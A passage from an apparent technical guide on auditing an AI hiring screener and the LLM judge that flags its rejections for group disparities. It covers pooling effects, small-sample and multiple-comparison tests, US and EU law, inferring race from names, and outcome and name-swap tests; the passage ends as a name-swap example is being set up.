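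An analyst can allow for this by calculating how many flags group B would get if group membership made no difference within a job. Job X has 200 flags among 5,000 rejections, and 500 of those rejections belong to group B, so group B would get 20 flags. Job Y has 360 flags among 3,000 rejections, half of them in group B, so group B would get 180. The expected total is therefore 200, which matches the actual total, so group B has no excess flags. The Mantel–Haenszel test is a standard way to combine such comparisons across jobs and check whether any remaining excess is larger than chance would produce.

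The employer may still have a problem. Perhaps the criteria for job Y are badly written and the screener makes more mistakes there, which would hurt a larger share of group B. Recruiters may also have steered group B's applicants towards job Y, and comparing people only within jobs would hide that.

### How pooling jobs can hide a gap

Combining jobs can also hide a real gap. Suppose each group has 1,000 rejections in each job. In job X the judge flags 4% of group A and 12% of group B, and in job Y it does the reverse. Both groups then have an overall flag rate of 8%, although one group's rate is three times the other's in each job.

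Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in real hiring data from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play a set of online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics trained each model on how at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role played the games, and it could use the same model for more than one position. The researchers counted any score below 0.5 as a rejection, because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

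Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants' applications and 52.5% of Black applicants'. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' researchers had also found no gap that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues argued that the federal guidelines were meant for individual jobs, so they repeated the test for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.62% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference.

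These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed the screening. Grouping the positions by type of occupation hid nearly all of this disparity, leaving only architecture and engineering jobs with an average impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

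The study examined a screener that scores games instead of résumés, not a judge, but pooling affects flag rates in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or whether the games predicted success at work, so they can't tell whether the disparities were justified. About 60% of applicants gave no race, which also limits the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's guidance may encourage the mistake of pooling. In the city's worked example, a software vendor gives the auditor data from several employers, and the calculation appears to merge them.

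### Small groups and many comparisons

Splitting the data by job leaves fewer people in each comparison. Suppose that for one job the judge flags 1 of 25 rejections in group A and 3 of 10 in group B. The ratio is 7.5 and z is 2.18, which looks significant, but the z-test relies on an approximation that works poorly with only four flags.

*Fisher's exact test* avoids the approximation by counting possible outcomes. There are 52,360 ways to place four flags on 35 rejections. In 3,210 of them, at least three of the flags land on group B's ten rejections. If flags fell at random, a result this lopsided would occur 6.1% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. BABL AI's audit criteria call for Fisher's test when a sample has fewer than 30 people and the z-test otherwise. Sample size alone is a poor guide for flags, because 50 rejections with a 7% flag rate would yield only three or four. A common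 rule of thumb is to use the z-test only if every cell of the table has an expected count of at least five.

Combining attributes shrinks the groups further, but it can reveal gaps that neither attribute shows by itself. In the worked example in New York City's rule, no sex or racial category has an impact ratio below 0.84, but when the table splits race by sex, the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789. That figure comes from 17 applicants, 7 of whom advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule also allows an auditor to leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. An auditor could therefore omit the only group in the example that falls below four-fifths, and could reasonably defend the omission because the ratio is based on so few applicants.

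Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. If an employer tests 20 jobs at the 5% level, on average one will show a statistically significant gap even if the judge is unbiased. Repeating the tests every month adds more false alarms.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an analyst reports. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if luck were the only cause. Suppose the tests for five jobs give p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The analyst sorts them from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which are one-fifth, two-fifths and so on of the 5% limit. The third p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the analyst reports the first three gaps. The fourth gap would have counted as significant if it had been the only one tested.

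In the pymetrics study, the correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants, so most of the apparent cases for Hispanic applicants could have been due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate. An employer monitoring its own judge can also collect more flags for jobs with a suspicious gap and see whether the gap persists.

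### Where the law stands

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) warn employers not to treat limited enforcement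 so far as a sign of low risk, because enforcement could tighten quickly. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Published audits are scarce. Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 116 by early November 2024, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human discretion. Under the city's rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A screener that rejects people by itself fits this description. A judge is harder to classify because its flags only determine which rejections a person reviews, but no one reviews the rest. An audit of the screener alone would miss the judge's effect on the outcome.

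The race and sex categories in Local Law 144 come from the EEO-1, a report on workforce demographics that larger employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end this requirement. If it does, the law will refer to categories that employers no longer have to report.

The federal government has also turned against the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. Under *disparate impact*, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and the employer can't show that the job requires it, even if nobody meant to discriminate. According to the federal personnel office, OPM, the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM has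 removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan shifts its focus from disparate impact to deliberate discrimination.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't abolish disparate impact liability, which is part of the Civil Rights Act. But a case about that liability is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

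Some states are moving the other way. Cunningham and Witt explain that, since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will let courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding discrimination claims. That gives employers there a reason to compare flag rates between groups, even though the law doesn't require an audit.

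Private lawsuits also continue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns Workday's screening software, the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed in 2025 on behalf of a group of applicants. The claim relies on disparate impact, so the applicants don't have to prove intent to reject older people. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. A Local Law 144 audit could not have shown whether it discriminates by age, because these audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity. The Uniform Guidelines don't apply to the federal age discrimination law.

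### The dispute over group-rate tests

Critics of group-rate tests argue that an employer that expects trouble whenever a ratio drops below 0.8 has a reason to choose people by race to bring it back up. A gap may also reflect real differences in qualifications among applicants. The Justice Department's opinion would therefore treat selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and make them much harder to challenge, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* explains.

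Former EEOC leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on deliberate discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes the more practical argument that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Under disparate impact law, an applicant who doesn't know how the model works can still question whether the system measures what the job requires.

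Both sides can cite the pymetrics data. The position-by-position test found disparities that didn't appear in the company's overall figures, but it couldn't show whether the games measured ability fairly. An employer with a gap in its judge's flags can learn more, because people can read the disputed rejections and compare them with the job criteria. The critics' objection would be strongest if the employer then lowered the threshold for flagging one racial group to even out the rates. If reviewers instead find that the screener misreads part-time experience, the employer can correct the screener's instructions for every applicant.

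## Where data on candidates' characteristics comes from

The calculations so far assume that the employer knows whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B. Usually it knows this for only some applicants. It can ask them, have people judge from videos or profiles, or infer each person's group from a name and address, using census statistics or a language model. All of these methods leave some people out or put them in the wrong group, which changes the measured gap in flag rates.

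### Asking applicants

The most direct source is a voluntary question on the application form, but many people skip it. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) for Gem, whose software uses an LLM to score and rank résumés, covers 15,946 applicants. Gender was unknown for 26% of them and race for 29%, and the impact ratios exclude these applicants.

Skipped answers do little harm beyond leaving the employer with less data if the judge flags the people who skip the question as often as the rest of their group. But suppose half of group B's flagged applicants skip it, compared with a quarter of all other applicants. This could happen if the screener misreads foreign qualifications and people who hold them are also wary of questions about race. The employer would then see 100 flags among 1,450 rejections in group B, or 6.9% instead of 10%. Group A would stay at 6%, so a gap of 4 points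 would look like one of 0.9. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) points out that health researchers have documented biases of this kind in patients' race records.

The employer doesn't know which group applicants belong to if they skipped the question, but it does know how often the judge flagged them, and it should report that rate separately. If the judge flags 12% of them and 6% of everyone else, skipping the question is related to being flagged, and the difference in flag rates between groups may be misleading when it's based only on those who answered.

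New York City requires published audits to state how many applicants fall in an unknown category. Auditors can't infer the missing data, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The inference methods below are therefore useful for an employer's own monitoring, but not for that audit. An employer with too little real data can use test data instead, as HackerRank did.

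### Coding by people

In *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had no self-reported race or gender for a set of applicants for teaching jobs, so a coder judged both from interview videos. A second coder checked 50 applicants and agreed on gender for 98% and on race for 90%. Pipal and colleagues had an assistant code 300 academics from public profiles. The assistant couldn't determine race for 63 of them, and a second coder agreed on race in 87% of the cases they could compare.

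Two coders can share the same wrong impression, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Coding also records how a person looks to others, which may differ from how that person identifies. Most applicants whom a screener rejects never reach a video interview, so they can't be coded from one. The coders should not know which applicants the judge flagged.

### Surname and address

The usual American substitute for missing race data is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, adopted it because most lenders outside the mortgage market may not collect customers' race. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the steps. Census tables give the racial make-up of people with each surname, and the share of each racial group's adults who live in each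 small area. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

For example, 73% of Americans with the surname Smith are White. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the other 27% as Black, although the real list divides them among five groups. Suppose a Smith lives in an area that is home to 5 of every million White adults in the country and 50 of every million Black adults.

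| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Smith | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Adults in the area, per million of the group | 5 | 50 |
| Product | 3.65 | 13.5 |
| Probability | 3.65 ÷ 17.15 = 21% | 13.5 ÷ 17.15 = 79% |

The second row uses the share of each group that lives in the area, rather than the area's racial mix, because the surname figures already reflect how common each group is nationally.

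The CFPB checked the method on 190,435 mortgage applications that reported the applicant's race. If you picked one Black applicant and one applicant of another race at random, the method would give the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The method had little predictive power for Native American and multiracial applicants. About a tenth of the population has a surname that isn't on the list the method uses.

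*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that BISG's probabilities are systematically inaccurate because the method wrongly assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, gives BISG's error rate among Florida voters as 15.1%. It also cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White.

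### What wrong labels do to the gap

Suppose a labelling method assigns 15% of each group to the other group, and the errors are unrelated to flags. It labels 900 of group A's 6,000 rejections as B, 54 of them flagged (6%), and 300 of group B's 2,000 rejections as A, 30 of them flagged (10%). The employer then sees 336 flags among 5,400 rejections labelled A (6.2%) and 224 among 2,600 labelled B (8.6%). The measured gap is 2.4 percentage points, while the true gap is 4.

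Most of the shrinkage comes from errors in group B. About 34.6% of the people labelled B belong to A, because 15% of the larger group is many people relative to the size of the smaller one. Only about 5.6% of those labelled A belong to B. If the employer knows the error rates, it can correct for the shrinkage. The measured gap is 1 − 0.056 − 0.346 = 0.598 of the true gap, so dividing the measured gap of 2.4 by 0.598 gives the true gap of 4.

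This correction fails if BISG's labelling errors are correlated with flags. In the example, group A could be White and group B Black, with the same number of wrong labels. BISG might label Black applicants from affluent areas as White. If the screener wrongly rejected many with strong careers, the judge might flag 30% of these mislabelled applicants, three times the average for Black applicants. BISG might also label White applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods as Black. If they more often have unusual careers that the screener misreads, the judge might flag 12% of them, twice the average for White applicants.

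| Wrong labels | Labelled A | Labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 10.0% | 4.0 points |
| Unrelated to flags | 6.2% | 8.6% | 2.4 points |
| B applicants labelled A have a 30% flag rate | 7.3% | 6.3% | −1.0 point |
| A applicants labelled B have a 12% flag rate | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.5 points |

The same overall accuracy can therefore hide, reverse or exaggerate a gap. According to *STRATA*, Greenwald and colleagues found that errors of this kind biased measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

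### Names that language models won't label

A language model can guess a person's race from a full name without an address. Pipal and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. All three models are well behind current ones, so the exact accuracy figures may be out of date.

Haiku looked the most accurate, with 89.3% of its labels correct for voters in the four main racial groups, but it labelled only half of those voters. It explicitly refused to label about 21% of them and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled. It gave no label for 75% of Black voters and 68% of White voters, compared with 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters.

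The voters Haiku didn't label mostly had names that were hard to classify. pyethnicity, a conventional classifier trained on voter files, was right for 90% of the voters Haiku labelled and 67% of those it didn't. When pyethnicity also skipped the half of voters with its least confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.1%, above Haiku's. In a smaller test, adding each voter's county to the request cut the share that Haiku labelled from 54% to 31%, although the county carries useful information about race.

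The missing labels also exaggerated the age gap between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older on average, but using Haiku's labels gave a difference of 10.3 years. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55 on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so the ones it did label were younger than average. If a judge flagged older applicants more often, labels like these would make its flag rate for Black applicants look too low. Using pyethnicity to fill in the missing labels almost eliminated the error in the age gap.

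Consensus among several models isn't a safe check of their labels. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models agreed on 86.4% of labels for Florida voters, but their average accuracy was 75.2%.

### Hard labels, weights and BIRDiE

An analyst can use each person's probability in several ways. A *hard label* assigns everyone to their most likely group, or to a group only if their probability is above some cut-off. The CFPB found that an 80% cut-off classified 8,314 mortgage applicants as Hispanic, while 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. The Smith above, with a 79% probability of being Black, would fall just below that cut-off and be counted as not Black.

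*Probability weights* avoid the cut-off by counting each person partly in each group. If the judge flags Smith's rejection, 0.79 of a flag goes to the Black total and 0.21 to the White total. But if Smith is Black, 0.21 of the flag has gone to the wrong group, so weighting also tends to bring the two groups' measured flag rates closer together.

*BIRDiE*, the method introduced in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), also uses the outcome, here whether an applicant was flagged, as evidence about race. It starts from the BISG probabilities and a first estimate of each group's flag rate. If the estimated rates are 10% for Black applicants and 6% for White ones, a flag raises the probability that Smith is Black from 79% to 86% (0.79 × 0.10 / (0.79 × 0.10 + 0.21 × 0.06)). Without a flag, the probability falls to 78%. The method then re-estimates the group rates from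 these new probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Pipal and colleagues compared the three approaches on a yes-or-no outcome, whether a voter was registered as a Democrat. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points.

| Method | Estimated gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 52.9 |
| Hard labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 |
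| Hard labels, BISG | 28.9 |
| Hard labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 |
| Probability weights, BISG | 22.2 |
| BIRDiE, using BISG | 54.9 |

Across all the tools, hard labels understated the gap by 36% to 65% and probability weights by 58% to 81%. The three main BIRDiE estimates were within 3 points of the truth. Adding the language models' answers to BISG made individual labels more accurate but didn't demonstrably improve BIRDiE's estimates.

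*ℓBISG* (2026) explains that BIRDiE assumes the outcome is unrelated to a person's name once race and location are known. An audit of flags may violate this assumption. If the judge reacts to names that sound Black, flags will depend on the name even among Black applicants. Removing names before either model reads the application makes the assumption more plausible. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* found that BIRDiE overestimated racial gaps in outcomes that vary strongly by place, while estimates from a language model's labels were close to the actual gaps. Flag rates could vary this strongly by place if an employer hires for different jobs in different cities.

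An estimate may also be too imprecise to measure a small gap. The 95% interval for the error in the BIRDiE estimate above was 4.3 points wide, more than the gap between groups A and B. Flags are rarer than Democratic registrations, which narrows the interval, but 8,000 rejections are a much smaller sample, which widens it. An employer with a gap of a few points would do better to improve the response rate on its form than to rely on an estimate.

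### Keeping the attributes away from the models

Keeping group membership in a separate file hides it from the screener and the judge, but the auditor still has to join it to the flags. The voluntary form can save its answers in that file under a random code instead of a name. Someone outside the hiring team keeps the table that links these codes to application numbers. At the end of the month, that person replaces the application numbers in the judge's log with the codes, and the auditor joins the jobs, decisions and flags to the answers. Hiring managers see only totals, and none for very small groups, because if a report showed that the judge flagged one of two disabled applicants for a job, colleagues could easily guess who it was.

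For BISG, a separate program can turn names and addresses into probabilities and pass on only the probabilities and codes.

A redacted application can still reveal an applicant's group. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from résumés and interview transcripts, then trained a simple model to predict race and gender from what remained. The model predicted them about as well as it did from the original documents. A judge could therefore treat groups differently even if it never saw a name or an answer from the form.

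### What the EU AI Act allows

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Age and sex are subject only to the ordinary rules on personal data. The AI Act originally let only the *providers* of high-risk AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them, use special categories to detect and correct bias. An employer that bought a screener is a *deployer*, so the provision didn't cover it.

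The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted that provision, Article 10(5), and replaced it with a wider one, Article 4a. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems, may now use special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Recruitment tools count as high-risk. Article 4a covers the deployer of a judge model whether or not the model itself counts as high-risk.

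The employer may use this data only if it can't detect and correct bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. For example, a name-swap test needs no real attributes, so the employer would have to explain why that test isn't enough. The employer must also limit reuse of the data, replace names with codes, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

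Another condition bars "other parties" from receiving or accessing the data. Read literally, this would exclude an independent auditor, but Article 4a doesn't specify whether a firm working on the employer's instructions counts as another party. An employer could avoid the problem by running the auditor's code itself and giving the auditor only the totals. The conditions probably also apply to ethnicity guessed from names, since the guess is itself information about someone's ethnic origin.

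Article 4a allows deployers to test for bias in this way but doesn't require it. The high-risk duties for recruitment tools start 16 months later than planned, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### Disability and other attributes that employers seldom record

The BABL AI audit of Gem's software listed nine protected attributes that it didn't test, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Age is the easiest of these to infer, because graduation and employment dates give a rough estimate. Names and addresses reveal almost nothing about disability, and US law sharply limits what an employer may ask about it before a job offer. Applicants may also fear that disclosing a disability will count against them.

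Suppose 800 of the 8,000 rejected applicants have a disability, and the judge flags 12% of them and 6.4% of the other 7,200. If all 800 disclosed their disability, the difference would be clearly statistically significant, with a z of 5.9. If only 50 did, the other 750 would be counted in the comparison group. If the judge flagged 6 of those 50, their rate would still be 12%, but z would fall to 1.4, well within the range of chance.

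The 50 may not be typical either. People who disclose a disability may be those whose applications already reveal it, for instance through a long career break, and the screener may treat them differently from people whose applications show no sign of one. Requests for adjustments to the hiring process identify a few more disabled applicants, but only those who need an adjustment and are willing to ask. An employer could collect the answers over a year instead of a month, which would make the sample larger but not more representative.

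## What a difference in flag rates can and cannot show

Suppose the judge flags 6% of group A's rejections and 10% of group B's, and all 8,000 rejections come from one job. The mix of jobs then can't explain the gap. It could still come from the screener or from the judge, and the employer would have to fix a different model in each case.

Some flags fall on wrong rejections and the rest on correct ones. Adding the two gives an identity that holds for any group:

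flag rate = sensitivity × screener error rate + false-flag rate × (1 − screener error rate).

Suppose 5.1% of group A's rejections are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of those and 2% of the correct ones. The flag rate is then 0.80 × 5.1% + 0.02 × 94.9%, or 6.0%. About 4.1 percentage points of this come from wrong rejections and 1.9 from correct ones. An employer that sees only the 6% can't split it this way, because other combinations of the three assumed rates would give the same total.

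### Three explanations

In case 1, the screener is at fault. Of its rejections in group B, 10.3% are wrong, perhaps because it ignores part-time payroll work, which is more common in that group. The judge has the same sensitivity and false-flag rate for both groups. It flags group B more often only because a larger share of that group's rejections are wrong.

In case 2, the difference in flag rates comes from the judge's errors. The screener is wrong in 5.1% of its rejections in both groups, but the judge wrongly flags 6.2% of the correct rejections in group B. Perhaps people in that group tend to describe their work in general terms, and the judge accepts "handled all payroll matters" as evidence of experience with pension deductions.

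In case 3, the judge shares the screener's bias. The screener is wrong in 15% of its rejections in group B, and the judge catches only 30% of these mistakes. This could happen if neither model recognises a foreign payroll certificate.

| | Group A | Group B, case 1: screener at fault | Group B, case 2: judge at fault | Group B, case 3: shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
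| Wrong rejections | 306 | 206 | 102 | 300 |
| Flags on wrong rejections | 245 | 165 | 82 | 90 |
| Flags on correct rejections | 114 | 36 | 118 | 34 |
| **Flag rate** | 6.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| **Upheld share** | 68% | 82% | 41% | 73% |
| Wrong rejections without a flag | 61 | 41 | 20 | 210 |
| **Errors among unflagged rejections** | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 11.2% |

The counts are rounded, which is why group A has 359 flags here instead of 360.

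### Reading the flagged and the unflagged rejections

Group B's flag rate is 10% whether the screener or the judge is at fault, but the share of those flags that reviewers uphold differs. If they uphold 82%, the judge is mostly finding real mistakes, and the employer should repair the screener. If they uphold only 41%, most of the flags are false, and the extra ones come from the judge.

In case 3, neither the flag rate nor the upheld share would raise suspicion. Group B's flag rate is 0.2 points higher than group A's and its upheld share is about 4 points higher, but with this many flags both differences could easily be due to chance. Yet 210 people in group B were wrongly rejected, and the difference in mistakes between the groups shows only in the rejections that the judge did *not* flag. If human readers checked 100 of these from each group, they would find about 1 mistake in group A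 and 11 in group B.

The flag rate, the upheld share and the error rate among unflagged rejections together determine every quantity on the right of the identity. For group B in case 3, flagged wrong rejections make up 6.2% × 73% = 4.5% of all rejections, and unflagged ones make up 93.8% × 11.2% = 10.5%. The screener error rate is the sum, 15%. The judge's sensitivity is 4.5 ÷ 15, or 30%. The remaining flags, 6.2% − 4.5% = 1.7% of all rejections, are false. Dividing that by the 85% of rejections that are correct gives a false-flag rate of 2%.

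Equal flag rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fair screening. In case 2, the flag rates differ even though the screener is equally accurate for both groups. In case 3, the rates are almost equal, but the screener makes errors roughly three times as often in group B as in group A.

Aiming for equal flag rates could do harm. Suppose the employer in case 1 tries to close the gap by telling the judge to flag only 6% of group B's rejections. That would cut the flags from 201 to 120. If reviewers still upheld 82% of them, the judge would catch about 99 wrong rejections instead of 165, and about 66 more wrongly rejected people would lose their second chance.

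### The outcome test

Comparing upheld shares is a form of the *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending. If a bank's loans to minority borrowers are repaid more often than its loans to White borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. Researchers have since used the test on police searches. If searches of one group turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of another, officers may be searching the first group on weaker evidence.

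A flag resembles a search, since the judge picks out a rejection and a reviewer then finds out whether it was wrong. On this reasoning, group B's low upheld share in case 2 suggests that the judge flags that group's rejections on weaker evidence. The same reasoning gives the wrong answer in case 1, where the judge performs identically for both groups. The upheld shares there, 82% for group B and 68% for group A, differ only because the screener makes more mistakes in group B, but an analyst would infer that the judge demands stronger evidence before flagging group B's rejections.

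*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the underlying problem with two types of driver in each racial group. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying something illegal, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find something illegal in 75% of searches of White drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test would point to discrimination against Black drivers even though officers apply the same standard to everyone.

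The test goes wrong because a success rate averages over everyone who clears the bar, including people far above it, and only the people close to the bar show where it is. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, could also affect a test of the judge's flags. If group B's wrong rejections were blatant and group A's were arguable, reviewers would uphold a larger share of group B's flags even if the judge applied the same bar to both groups.

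It also seems to happen in practice. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the White ones, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. By the outcome test, police were discriminating against White drivers. Simoiu and colleagues instead used a statistical model, the *threshold test*, to estimate both how suspicion is distributed in each group and how much suspicion leads to a search. They estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for White drivers, so officers were searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

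An employer would struggle to copy the threshold test because it relies on assumptions about the shape of each group's distribution and needs data from several departments to separate the bar from that distribution. Instead of departments, the employer would presumably have to use several jobs, each with enough flags.

### Combining the two tests

Gaebler and Goel (2025) gave a simpler reply to the objection in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. They infer a double standard only if the decision rates and the success rates both indicate one. Applied to a judge, the rule is that group B faces a higher bar for a flag if the judge flags group B's rejections less often and reviewers uphold those flags more often. If both differences are reversed, group B faces a lower bar. Any other combination is inconclusive.

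| Group B compared with group A | Flag rate | Upheld share | Result of the combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: screener at fault | Higher | Higher | Inconclusive |
| Case 2: judge at fault | Higher | Lower | Lower bar for flagging group B |
| Case 3: shared bias | About equal | Slightly higher | Inconclusive |

The combined test does not wrongly find the judge biased in case 1, and it detects the problem in case 2. It detects no problem in case 3, even though the judge misses 70% of the wrong rejections in group B and only 20% in group A. Gaebler and Goel warn that there can be real discrimination even when the result is inconclusive.

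Gaebler and Goel prove that the combined test is right under one main assumption. As rejections become more likely to be wrong, given everything known about them, group B's share of them must either keep rising or keep falling. If it does, at least one of the two simple tests must point the right way, so when they agree, both are right. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data from lending, bail decisions, police stops and law school admissions.

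The assumption can fail when one group is much easier to assess than the other. The 2024 preprint of *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives the example of a bank that lends to anybody with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The bank lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and the groups repay 62% and 67% of their loans, respectively. Both simple tests suggest a higher bar for the second group, even though the bank applies the same 50% bar to both. Something similar could happen with flags if one group's applications followed a familiar format and the other's didn't.

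The choice of test can change the conclusion. Gaebler and Goel examined 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies. By the outcome test alone, about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people, a result that contradicts most earlier research. The combined test found discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and was inconclusive for nearly all the others.

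Both tests also need an unbiased record of outcomes. Police either find a weapon or they don't, but a reviewer has to decide whether a rejection was wrong. Suppose the reviewers in case 1 share some of the screener's prejudice and dismiss half of the correct flags in group B. The share of group B's flags that they uphold falls from 82% to 41%, the same as in case 2, and the employer would blame the judge for a problem caused by the screener and the reviewers.

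### When a model uses group membership as a clue

Even with perfect records, outcome tests can miss a decision-maker that uses group membership as evidence. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) encountered this problem in *Bias at the Borderline*, which studies a selection process with two stages, like a screener and a judge. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers score each paper, and a senior academic called an area chair decides the borderline ones. ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects, so the researchers could track what happened to most of them.

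The study covered 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025. At the same reviewer scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. The gap reappeared in 2026, at 2.8 points. If the chairs had held these papers to a higher bar, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have been better than other papers that got the same decision. Instead, both groups received fewer citations than those papers. This doesn't settle whether the chairs applied a higher bar, because famous institutions attract citations for reasons other than quality.

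The gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors had already posted them online under their own names, and 0.2 points among the rest. This may be because chairs recognised the authors and treated a famous institution as a sign of quality. If that sign is accurate, borderline papers will turn out equally good whoever wrote them, and an outcome test will show nothing wrong.

A judge could pass an outcome test in the same way. If the screener makes more mistakes in group B, an applicant's membership of group B is evidence that a rejection is wrong. A judge that used this evidence would be treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute, but its upheld shares might look normal.

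Careful reading of the rejections is similarly limited. It can show that a larger share of group B's rejections are wrong, but not that the screener treats the two groups differently. Suppose the screener rejects 10% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their group. If 33% of group A's applicants and 51% of group B's are qualified, about 5% of group A's rejections and 10% of group B's will be wrong, roughly as in case 1. The shares differ only because more of group B's applicants are qualified.

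### Changing the name for one model at a time

A *name-swap test* directly checks whether the system treats applicants differently because of their group. The tester runs the same application twice and changes only the signals of group membership, such as the applicant's name, so any consistent difference in the result must come from those signals. With two models, the tester can change the name for the screener only, for the judge only, for both or for neither.

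Suppose an employer takes 1,000 applications from people who meet every requirement, so that every rejection is a mistake. The screener rejects 50 of them under names typical of group A and 100 under names typical of group B. The judge flags 80% of these rejections when it reads a group A name and 60% when it reads a group B name. The table shows how many qualified people are rejected without a flag.

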